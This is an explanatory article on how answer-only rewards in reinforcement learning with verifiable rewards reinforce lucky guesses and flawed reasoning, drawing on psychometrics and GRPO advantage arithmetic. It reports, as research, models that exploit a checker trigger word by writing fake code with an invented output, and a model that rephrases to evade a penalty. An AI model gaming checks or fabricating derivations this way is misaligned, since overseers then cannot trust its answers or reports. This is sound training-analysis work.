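# Lucky guesses in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and corrections from psychometrics

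## How answers are rewarded in training, and what counts as a lucky guess

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a response, the program compares the final answer with a stored reference, and the training algorithm makes responses that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. The name comes from Tülu 3, a 2024 recipe for the later stages of training a language model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such checking programs, most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

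The best-known early success of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reward covered the final answer and the layout of the response, but not the reasoning. The developers left the reasoning out because they suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would hold the model back, and because they had seen models learn to exploit neural networks used to assign rewards.

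The drawback of that choice is that guessing the right answer earns the same reward as working it out. Exams have the same problem, and there is a long literature on it in psychometrics, the study of how to measure ability with tests.

### One training step

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, trained a small model on questions from medical board exams. In one question, a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has felt burning on urination for a day. She has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. Which treatment is best? The choices, cut from six to four, are (A) ceftriaxone, (B) ciprofloxacin, (C) doxycycline and (D) nitrofurantoin. The reference answer is D.

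The model now answers this question eight times. Each complete response, including both reasoning and answer, is a rollout. Sampling involves chance, so the eight rollouts differ. Suppose three end in D and five end in other letters.

In rollout 1 the model reasons that the absence of fever and kidney tenderness suggests a bladder infection. It rules out doxycycline and ciprofloxacin because doctors avoid them in pregnancy, and ceftriaxone because it is an injection for more serious cases, which leaves nitrofurantoin. In rollout 2 the model restates the symptoms, reaches no conclusion, and picks a letter at random, which happens to be D. In rollout 3 it recalls that nitrofurantoin is the usual answer to questions about urinary infection in pregnancy, and makes up a derivation from two false claims, that the woman has a kidney infection and that nitrofurantoin is the standard drug for kidney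 infections.

The checker extracts the letter, compares it with D, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Rollouts 1, 2 and 3 all earn 1. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of rule to train a medical model called AlphaMed, with eight rollouts per question. A response earned 1 if it ended with the right letter in a correctly formatted box, and 0 otherwise.

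The training algorithm doesn't use these rewards raw. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each rollout with the others for the same question. Write rᵢ for the reward of rollout i. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

where std is the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Subtracting the mean turns "was this right?" into "was this better than the model usually does on this question?", so a correct answer to a question the model mostly fails counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one. Here the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484.

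A common variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, keeps the subtraction and drops the division:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈)

| Rollout | How the response reaches its answer | Answer | Reward | Advantage, Dr. GRPO | Advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound reasoning | D | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
| 2 | Random pick | D | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
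| 3 | Recall, with an invented derivation | D | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
| 4 to 8 | Various | A, B or C | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because the standard deviation is largest when half the rollouts are right and shrinks as more of them agree. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. Suppose rollout 2, the random pick, had been the only correct one of the eight. Its advantage would rise from 0.625 to 0.875 under Dr. GRPO, but would roughly double under GRPO, from 1.29 to 2.65. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero under either formula and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that GRPO, Dr. GRPO and a third algorithm, DAPO,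 which discards such groups, each adjust this standard deviation in a different way.

The last step is the update. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token in a rollout receives the advantage of the whole rollout. The algorithm adjusts the model so that each token in rollouts 1 to 3 becomes somewhat more likely in its context and each token in rollouts 4 to 8 somewhat less likely, with a cap on how far one update can go. It doesn't credit or blame individual reasoning steps, so the false sentence about a kidney infection in rollout 3 receives the same +1.29 as the letter D. If one of the five failed rollouts contains sound reasoning until a slip in the last line, the update makes the sound sentences less likely too.

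Original GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours shorter correct responses, and guesses tend to be short. If rollout 2, the guess, had 20 tokens and rollout 1 had 400, each token in the guess would get twenty times the weight. Dr. GRPO removes this division too.

Each training step repeats this process for many questions, and a run has many steps. The AlphaMed run used 64 questions per step for 300 steps, or about 150,000 rollouts. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32 questions per step, with 16 rollouts each, for 10,400 steps, or more than five million rollouts.

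### Lucky guesses and unjustified correct answers

A lucky guess is a correct answer that the model chose without reasoning or knowledge to support it. Rollout 2 is an example. If the model answers the same question again with the same kind of response, it will choose D about one time in four.

In rollout 3, the stated reasoning doesn't lead to the answer, but luck has little to do with it, since the model would probably answer nitrofurantoin again on another attempt. An unjustified correct answer is any correct answer that its reasoning does not support. This wider class includes lucky guesses, recalled answers with invented derivations, and answers reached through errors that cancel, as when a student drops a minus sign twice. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the model begins with a correct analysis, makes serious mistakes in enumerating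 the cases, and still reaches the right final answer.

A response can combine sound reasoning with a guess. For example, the model might correctly rule out ciprofloxacin and doxycycline because of the pregnancy, then pick at random between the remaining two options. Its reasoning supports only "A or D", so the last step is a guess, but a much better informed one than rollout 2, with a one in two chance of being right instead of one in four. Real responses are probably more often like this than pure guesses.

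The checker can't distinguish these cases because it scores only the final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give each response two marks, one for whether the chain of reasoning is correct and complete and one for whether the answer is correct. They set the reward equal to the second mark alone. If rollouts 1 and 2 swapped reasoning texts but kept their letters, every reward in the group would stay the same. The first mark is also much harder to produce, because judging an argument about antibiotics takes a reader who knows some medicine, whereas a few lines of code can compare two letters.

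Even that reader could miss a guess, since a model can choose a letter first and then write a fluent justification. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar partway through training, when their model began to open its reasoning with the answer ("The correct answer is C") and explain it only afterwards. When they penalised the habit, the model switched to other wordings that revealed the answer early.

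For Gupta and Joshi, whether the checker made a mistake here depends on what the designer wanted the reward to stand for. If it should stand for a correct final answer, rollouts 2 and 3 deserve their 1, and if it should stand for valid reasoning, both are false positives. The first reading may be enough for someone who only needs an answer key filled in, but it is a poor fit for a model that people will consult about new patients, where there is no key and the answer depends on the reasoning. The choice matters in practice, since *FAPO* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct rollouts across various models. In experiments on questions that combine images and text, *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that answer-only training raised average accuracy but did not change the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning.

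### How the answer format sets the odds

A blind guess is rewarded more often when there are fewer possible answers. If a question has k equally likely answers and the model guesses blindly in each of n rollouts, the chance that at least one guess is correct is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. With four options and eight rollouts, this is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%.

| Possible answers | One blind guess succeeds | At least one of 8 succeeds | At least one of 16 succeeds |
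|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The last row fits a competition like the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With batches the size of AlphaMed's, 64 questions with eight rollouts each, a model guessing at random would receive about 128 rewards per batch on four-option questions, but only about one every two batches on questions with a thousand possible answers.

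These figures are idealised, because models choose some letters and numbers more often than others and competition answers aren't spread evenly over the integers. Real guesses therefore succeed more often than the figures suggest on some questions and less often on others. Partial knowledge also raises the odds. *Guessing*, a chapter from a text on educational measurement, gives the example of a test-taker who can rule out three of a question's five options, which raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) says that a model can earn an undeserved reward on multiple-choice questions by guessing at random or by eliminating options that are obviously wrong. It regards the space of possible answers to open-ended questions as effectively unbounded.

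A larger answer space does much less to prevent the other unjustified answers. A model that has memorised "nitrofurantoin" can write the word as easily as it can pick the corresponding letter in a multiple-choice question. The miscounted cases in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon* show that flawed work can also lead to a correct result without random choice.

### The parallel with exams

In test theory, a question is an item, the correct option is the key, and a wrong option is a distractor. An examinee who leaves an item blank has omitted it. The counterpart for a language model is abstention, such as answering "I don't know". Under the rule in the example, an abstention earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Examiners call this number-right scoring, in which each correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of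 Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a teaching text for people who build tests, recommends telling examinees plainly that under such a rule they should answer every item, even if they have to guess. A language model isn't told this in training, but it too can expect a higher reward from guessing than from abstaining.

Testers have argued over guessing since multiple-choice tests spread in the early twentieth century. According to Frary, many educators thought of points won by guessing as ill gotten, and one early response was to subtract a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the score. In 1952, Freeman's *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, written for the American testing organisation ETS, reviewed the research and found that the experiments allowed no broad generalisation.

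The parallel with exams is limited because scores in training change the model. An exam leaves the examinee more or less unchanged, so a lucky guess distorts only one score, and good and bad luck partly even out over a long test. In training, rewarding rollout 2 makes the model slightly more likely to write similar responses.

A related idea is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If a model reports 80% confidence in each of a hundred answers and about eighty are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, and it is separate from accuracy. A model that guesses blindly among four options and reports 25% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong. The 1-or-0 reward does not depend on stated confidence, so rollout 2 would receive the same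 1 whether the model called its answer a guess or a certainty.

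## When a lucky guess is reinforced and when it is not

A lucky guess earns a reward of 1 and an unlucky one earns 0. The training algorithm compares each reward with the mean for its group of responses, so over many attempts, guessing becomes more common only if it succeeds more often than the model's responses do on average.

### Guessing compared with working

Suppose a model responds to a question in one of two ways. In a share w of its rollouts it works the problem, and succeeds with probability s. In the rest it guesses, and succeeds with probability g. The mean reward is

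μ = ws + (1 − w)g

and the expected advantage of a guess, before any division by the standard deviation, is

g − μ = g − ws − (1 − w)g = w(g − s)

The expected advantage of working is (1 − w)(s − g), which always has the opposite sign. Here are three cases for a four-option question (g = 0.25) on which half the rollouts guess (w = 0.5):

| Success rate when working, s | Mean reward | Expected advantage of guessing | Expected advantage of working |
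|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.475 | −0.225 | +0.225 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

In the top row, the model is good at the material, and training discourages guessing fairly strongly even though a quarter of guesses earn the full reward. In the middle row, training on average neither encourages nor discourages guessing. In the bottom row, working through the question does worse than chance, which can happen when the distractors are good. In the example of the pregnant woman, a model that mistakes the bladder infection for a kidney infection may well reason its way to ceftriaxone, while a model that picks a letter at random avoids that answer three times in four.

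In a real group, the mean includes the rollout's own reward. Bay and Yearick show that this multiplies each centred advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of rollouts. The factor is 7/8 for a group of eight, and it doesn't change the sign of any advantage.

Whether working through a problem beats guessing depends on the answer format. Working has to succeed more than once in a thousand attempts when there are a thousand equally likely answers, but more than half the time when there are only two.

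The expected advantage of a guess also depends on w, the fraction of rollouts in which the model works the problem. If w is only 0.05 and s = 0.7, a guess has an expected advantage of −0.0225, because each guess is compared mostly with other guesses. Worked responses get a large positive advantage, but they are rare. If a single adjustable parameter sets the odds between working and guessing, the average update to it is proportional to w(1 − w)(s − g), which is about a fifth as large at w = 0.05 as at w = 0.5. A model that mostly guesses is therefore slow to unlearn the habit, even on questions it could solve.

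Small groups make this worse. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the chance that a group of N rollouts produces an update without containing any response from some rare class of correct ones. If τ is the probability of such a response and μ the overall success rate, the chance is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

In the case just described, τ is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 and μ is about 0.27. In roughly 67% of groups of eight rollouts, the only rewarded responses are lucky guesses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses an idealised model to describe a similar problem, in which training settles on a wrong type of response before the rare correct ones are sampled.

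All of these quantities change during training. Practice can raise s, but a model that has stopped working through hard questions gets little practice on them. Training might therefore favor guessing early on, even for questions where working would have earned more reward later.

### Length penalties

Developers often penalise long responses to save computation. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a penalty under which a correct response of L tokens earns 1 − γL, where γ is a small number, and a wrong response earns 0. If γ = 0.001, a correct worked response of 400 tokens earns 0.60 and a lucky guess of 20 tokens earns 0.98. Working then has to succeed at least 41% of the time to earn as much on average as blind guessing among four options, up from 25% without the penalty. If the penalty also applies to wrong responses, the threshold rises to 63%, because each worked response loses 0.38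 more than a guess whether or not it is correct.

*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to the correctness reward often lowers performance. Guessing is probably part of the reason. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation model that predicts users' search queries, notes that a response can be short because the request needs little thought or because the model ignores the input and falls back on a common query. When a fixed penalty was applied continuously, the model lost its reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its queries tied to the input.

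The damage depends on how much reasoning a question needs. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model could cut its reasoning by 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and still get the answers right. Once responses became shorter than the model needed, accuracy collapsed.

### The weight of a lone correct answer

The advantages so far have been centred, as in Dr. GRPO. Original GRPO also divides them by the group's standard deviation, so if k of G rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k). A single correct rollout among eight therefore gets √7 ≈ 2.65, as in the earlier example. This is the largest advantage a rollout in a group of eight can get under any reward scheme, because the eight standardised advantages sum to zero and their squares average 1.

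| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each, GRPO | Advantage of each, Dr. GRPO | Size of the group's update, GRPO | Size of the group's update, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The last two columns come from Bay and Yearick's result that a group's total update points from the average wrong response towards the average right one, with a length that depends only on k and G. The lone correct rollout gets more weight than any other single response, but its group gets less total weight than an evenly split group, about two-thirds as much under GRPO and less than half as much under Dr. GRPO.

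Lucky guesses are most common where this weight is greatest. When a model guesses blindly eight times among four options, exactly one guess is correct about 27% of the time. In the table of three cases above, guesses supply 26% of the correct answers when working out the answer succeeds 70% of the time, but 62.5% when it succeeds only 15% of the time. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) calls the part of the weight that comes from guessing the "spurious advantage". The paper estimates that guesses made up 53% of a small untrained model's correct answers on AQuA, a test of five-option algebra questions, and 23% on SAT-Math. These estimates assume that the model picks uniformly at random whenever it doesn't know the answer.

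With rewards of 1 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the expected advantage of guessing by a positive number, whatever the group size, so it can't change the sign of that advantage. It can change the balance between questions. In large groups, the −0.225 in the table becomes −0.45, while the +0.05 becomes +0.125. Suppose a model has one general tendency to guess and trains on a mixture of these two kinds of question. The tendency grows if hard questions make up more than 82% of the mixture under Dr. GRPO, or more than 78% under GRPO, which is a fairly small difference.

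The extra weight on lone hits is often useful in open-ended mathematics, because a lone hit there is usually a rare piece of good reasoning. Plyusov and colleagues deliberately keep it. They multiply each group's advantages by a power of (1 − k/G), where k is the number of correct rollouts and G is the group size. This shrinks the advantages in groups where most rollouts are correct and leaves those of lone hits almost unchanged. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (an open model family from Alibaba) trained with GRPO and eight rollouts, the method raised the average chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3% on mathematics benchmarks.

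*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) goes further and argues that small groups give rare correct answers on hard questions too little weight. It took questions with exactly one correct answer in eight rollouts and sampled 128 rollouts for each to measure its success rate more carefully. The rate was below one in eight for 24 of 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and for 15 of 50 from another mathematics set. For the others, more than half in both sets, the single correct answer had already received at least as much weight as it should have. On a four-option question, blind guessing would produce two correct answers in eight on average, so there is little reason to treat a single one as a discovery.

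Wang and colleagues try to remove the extra weight with SignBalance, a method that gives every correct rollout an advantage of 1 and divides an equal negative total among the wrong ones. A lucky hit and a reasoned one on the same question still receive the same credit, but questions with few hits count for less. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the average over eight benchmarks rose from 34.2% with GRPO to 36.6%. SAT-Math rose from 65.6% to 71.9% and AQuA from 29.5% to 35.4%, while MATH-500, which has open answers, fell from 56.6% to 53.6%.

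Fewer rewarded guesses probably don't explain these gains. The model trained on MATH, which is not multiple-choice. Wang and colleagues class 56% of its questions as guessable, but by their own estimates a blind guess would be right only about 1.5% of the time, averaged over the whole set. The most common answer, "2", is right for 2.7% of the questions. The SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/64, so that gap is probably four questions. Dr. GRPO, which also reduces the weight of lone hits, averaged 34.2%, the same as GRPO.

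### Adding to the rewards or multiplying them

The division has another consequence, which matters for every correction in later sections. Suppose a developer replaces each reward r in a group by ar + b, with a positive. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the standardised advantage is

(ar + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (r − μ) / σ

which is what it was before. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives this proof, and *SetGRPO* (2026) checked the result by applying four such transformations to stored groups of responses. The training coefficients showed no systematic change.

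Many natural corrections for guessing therefore have no effect under GRPO. Examples include subtracting 0.25 from every reward on a four-option question, halving the rewards on questions that are easy to guess, and giving wrong answers −1/3 instead of 0. GRPO produces the same advantages as long as a question's rollouts can receive only two rewards and right answers receive the higher one. An effective correction has to treat rollouts within the group differently, for instance by giving abstentions a third value or by giving a lower reward to correct answers with unsound reasoning.

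In Dr. GRPO, adding a constant to all of a question's rewards has no effect, but multiplying them does, so halving the rewards halves the question's influence. *ViRA* (2026) shows that the same is true of a method that divides by a single scale for the whole batch.

Standardisation can also magnify tiny differences. *ViRA* shows that if all rewards in a group of N rollouts are equal except for a small penalty on one, that rollout's advantage is −√(N − 1) however small the penalty is. In a group of 12 that is −3.32, more than three times the −1 that a wrong answer gets in an evenly split group. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which limits this effect for very tiny penalties.) If a slight length penalty applies to a question where every rollout fails, only length distinguishes the rollouts, so GRPO rewards the shortest failures as strongly as if the penalty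 were larger, and these are likely to be the guesses.

### The case that answer-only rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final answer favours correct reasoning anyway. Let α be the probability that a response with correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same probability for a response with flawed reasoning. If p is the share of responses with correct reasoning, then in a large group the expected advantages are

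correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

This is the earlier formula with reasoning sorted by quality instead of strategy, and GRPO's division included. Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, which they call logical coherence, and that groups are large enough for stable averages. Under these assumptions, they conclude that each update makes correct reasoning more likely.

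Training can favour guessing over attempting a problem even when α > β, which is plausible as a statement about averages, because an attempt may not produce correct reasoning. In the bottom row of the first table, half the rollouts guess and worked attempts succeed 15% of the time. Suppose 5% of the attempts contain correct reasoning and always reach the right answer, while the other 95% contain errors and reach it 10.5% of the time, because the errors often lead to a distractor. Before standardisation, the expected advantages are +0.80 for correct reasoning, +0.05 for guesses and −0.095 for flawed attempts. Flawed responses as a whole, guesses included, average about −0.02, which is negative, as the theorem requires. Yet training makes guessing more likely, at the expense of attempts that might have improved with practice.

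A different problem arises when the model recalls the answer and invents a derivation. If it always remembers the answer, its flawed responses succeed as often as its sound ones, so α − β is zero on that question. If every rollout reaches the correct answer, there is no update, so training does not correct the false derivation. Wen and colleagues saw something similar after 180 steps of their own training run, when accuracy on the easier training questions was close to 100% but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. They acknowledge that biases from earlier training can produce right answers by coincidence, and that reinforcement learning may then strengthen those biases.

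The requirement of large groups is less of a worry, because using a small group slows learning without reversing its direction. According to Bay and Yearick, a group of eight on a question with a 5% success rate gives 54% of the average update that a very large group would give.

The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K sampled responses has the right answer, so it includes lucky guesses. To test their argument, Wen and colleagues used their own measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if its answer and its chain of thought (CoT) are both correct. In the running example, three of eight rollouts reach the right letter, but only one does so by sound reasoning. For four rollouts drawn at random from the eight, Pass@4 is 93% and CoT-Pass@4 is 50%.

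They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. A smaller model judged each chain of reasoning three times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the untrained model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K as K grew, a pattern other researchers had taken as a sign that training adds no new ability. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024. The untrained model often reached correct answers through bad arguments. In one problem, its solution treated a rhombus as a square, placed the intersection of the diagonals at an impossible point, and still arrived at the correct answer of 480.

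This is decent evidence that answer-only rewards can improve reasoning, but the setting was favourable. Blind guesses almost never succeed on the AIME, so even mediocre reasoning can beat them. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier sets, and absent on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

Other tests gave more mixed results. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's reasoning affects its answer, and whether the reasoning is sufficient to reach that answer. Training often raised accuracy without improving either. But on the hardest MATH problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, the measure of the reasoning's effect rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and the measure of its sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the calculation above, because a large gain in accuracy means that working through the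 problem has come to earn much more reward than guessing. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that training made individual steps on GSM8K more consistent with each other, but notes that consistent steps can still form an invalid argument.

### Is a guess a random error or an exploitable one?

If the designer wants to reward sound reasoning, a lucky guess is a false positive by the checker. Many studies examine how checker errors affect training. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the kind of error matters more than its frequency.

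Random errors mostly slow learning. If the checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of the responses it should reject, and rejects a share ρ⁻ of those it should accept, the centred training signal shrinks by a factor J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. For a checker that sees only answers, ρ⁺ is β and ρ⁻ is 1 − α, so J is the same α − β as in the argument of Wen and colleagues. With sound reasoning that always succeeds and blind guesses among four options, J is 0.75, which sounds quite harmless. (Some versions of GRPO correct for known error rates, and the section on item response theory takes them up.)

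In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a Qwen model trained with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were flipped. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. Tolerance for flipped rewards varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the simple theory predicted only slower learning.

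Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that also accepted any response containing a particular word. A small Qwen model reached 85.6% accuracy with a clean checker and 64.3% when the word was "Certainly". When the word was "python", its accuracy fell from 20.6% before training to 0.6%, because it learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. That habit is harder to combine with correct arithmetic than saying "Certainly" is. Across many three-word triggers, the worst outcomes came from phrases that were already common before training and tended to accompany wrong answers.

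A guess falls between the two groups. The error isn't random in the sense Egashira and colleagues use, because it depends on what the model does, and the model can trigger it more often by guessing more. But a guess is rewarded only some of the time. In the closest experiment, their triggers also worked only some of the time. When "python" was rewarded 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the model no longer exploited the trigger, and training was close to normal.

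At the start, a trigger was rewarded half the time, while the model's arithmetic was right only a fifth of the time. The trigger should therefore have spread, going by the formula for w(g − s) alone. Presumably the model's arithmetic improved past 50% before the trigger became common. If so, the outcome depends on whether the model learns to do the task or to use the trigger faster.

The race suggests that lucky guesses behave much like random noise on questions the model soon learns to solve. A blind guess among four options is rewarded even less often than the half-time trigger. The race also suggests that guessing becomes an exploitable error on questions where working out the answer continues to succeed less often than chance, because guessing keeps earning more reward. Guessing has a head start over an unusual trigger word, since a model can guess on any question from the first step.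 Recalled answers differ from guesses because they are rewarded nearly every time.

### What a model learns from one rewarded guess

When rollout 2 picks D at random and earns its reward, the update makes the model more likely to give the correct answer, D, to this question. It also makes the model more likely to restate the symptoms and pick a letter without reasoning, and this habit may carry over to other questions.

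How much a lucky guess reinforces guessing depends on the other rollouts in the group. If all eight rollouts guess in the same way, the positive and negative advantages cancel on the text they share, and only the choice of letter changes. The model learns the answer, but its tendency to guess stays the same. If the failed rollouts are real attempts to solve the problem, guessing is part of what separates the right responses from the wrong ones, so the update strengthens it.

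Repeating a question can change whether guessing is reinforced. Suppose working through a four-option question succeeds half the time, and half the rollouts guess instead. The expected centred advantage of guessing is −0.125. If the question comes back after the model has partly memorised the letter, so that an unreasoned answer is right 60% of the time, the advantage rises to +0.05. Training now reinforces recalling the answer over working it out.

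A run that uses each question only once avoids this feedback. Egashira and colleagues did this by generating new sums at every step. The memorised letter then no longer helps the model, but any habit of guessing it has learned still applies to the next question.

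## Measuring how many rewarded answers are unjustified

The calculations so far depend on how often a model guesses and how often its guesses succeed. A developer can estimate both from the training logs, which can keep every rollout with its reward. The hard part is identifying which rewarded answers were justified.

The spurious reward rate is a share of all rollouts, and it is easy to confuse with the share of rewarded rollouts that lack sound reasoning. In the example of the pregnant woman, two of the eight rollouts earned a reward without sound reasoning, so the spurious reward rate is 25%. Those two are 67% of the three rewarded rollouts. Most studies report the second percentage, and percentages in this section are shares of correct answers unless otherwise noted.

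### Auditing a run with a judge

An audit starts with a random sample of rewarded rollouts from several points in the run. To measure what training reinforces, a developer should sample only from groups with mixed rewards, since other groups produce no update. Estimating a share of unjustified answers near 30% to within five percentage points takes about 320 rollouts.

A strong model, the judge, then reads each rollout and looks for errors. In *FAPO*, the judge gets the question, the reference answer and the response split into numbered paragraphs, and must return the number of the first paragraph that contains an error, or −1 if there is none. A paragraph number is more informative than a yes or no, and harder to guess. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tell their judge to ignore errors that the response later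 corrects.

Next, people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts check a subset of the solutions. Their labels give the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged solutions that are flawed, and its recall, which is the share of flawed solutions that it flags.

Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, with human annotators on 859 solutions to mathematics problems with correct final answers. The judge flagged 388 solutions as flawed. The annotators found flaws in 304, of which the judge had flagged 295, so its precision was 76% and its recall 97%. The paper's figures of 98.1% and 83.2% are the precision and recall for identifying sound solutions. Using the judge alone would have given a flawed share of 45% instead of 35%.

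| Question set | Correct solutions | Flawed, by hand | Flagged by the judge | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% | 30% | 47% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% | 51% | 78% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% | 52% | 86% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% | 87% |

The judge wrongly flagged 13% to 19% of the sound solutions in every set. On MATH-500, where most solutions are sound, these false alarms outnumbered the real flaws. The judge's precision therefore depends on the share of solutions that are flawed. If that share differs, a developer can't apply the precision measured on one set of questions to another, or the precision measured early in a run to a later stage.

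Judges can also miss a lot. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, first used a single model to look for shortcuts in solutions to hard science problems, whether or not the final answers were right. In physics it flagged about 13% of the solutions from three strong models. Experts with PhDs in the field agreed with only 54% of its flags, but they also found shortcuts in 17% of the solutions it had passed. The corrected share is

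0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87% ≈ 22%

and about two-thirds of it comes from solutions that the judge had passed. A hand check that covers only flagged solutions would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction, from 13% down to 7%.

The estimate also depends on which model is the judge. When Ren and colleagues gave the same 300 solutions to three leading models, two flagged about 26% and the third flagged 46%. Using the same judge and prompt for the whole run at least makes the trend readable, even if the estimated rate is inaccurate.

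### How common flawed reasoning is

*FAPO* reports that 20% to 40% of the correct rollouts from three models were flawed. The models had 1.7, 7 and 70 billion parameters and were tested before any further training. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had a precision of 85% and a recall of 91% on a separate set of correct solutions. As the 7-billion-parameter model then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, its accuracy rose steadily, while the flawed share of its correct answers stayed at about 30%. The model therefore wrote more and more flawed answers that earned the full reward.

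This is a little surprising, because *FAPO* found that the flawed share was highest on questions the model rarely answered correctly and much lower on those it usually did. If training had only raised the model's success rate on each question, the overall share should have fallen. The paper's explanation is that rewarding flawed answers leads the model to keep producing them. Another possibility is that questions the model used to fail every time kept entering the count, and its first successes on them were mostly flawed. Both probably contribute.

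*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs pass. Here too, the amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat during training. Weak tests are a fault in the checker and have little to do with guessing, but they are easier to audit than lucky guesses because a developer can run the rewarded programs against stricter tests.

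The share of correct answers that are unjustified depends heavily on answer format. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary answer-only rewards, the judge in *FAPO* flagged 16% and 11% of correct answers on two years of AIME problems, but 46% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Hand checks of 20 correct answers from each set found 4 and 1 flawed answers for the two AIME years and 10 for GPQA-Diamond. These samples are too small for precise estimates (10 out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 27% to 73%), but they also show a higher share on GPQA-Diamond.

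Lucky guesses could account for most of that gap. The model scored 51% on GPQA-Diamond. If it solved some questions and picked uniformly among the four options on the rest, it solved about 35% of the questions and guessed another 16% correctly, so guesses made up about 32% of its correct answers.

### What the flaws look like

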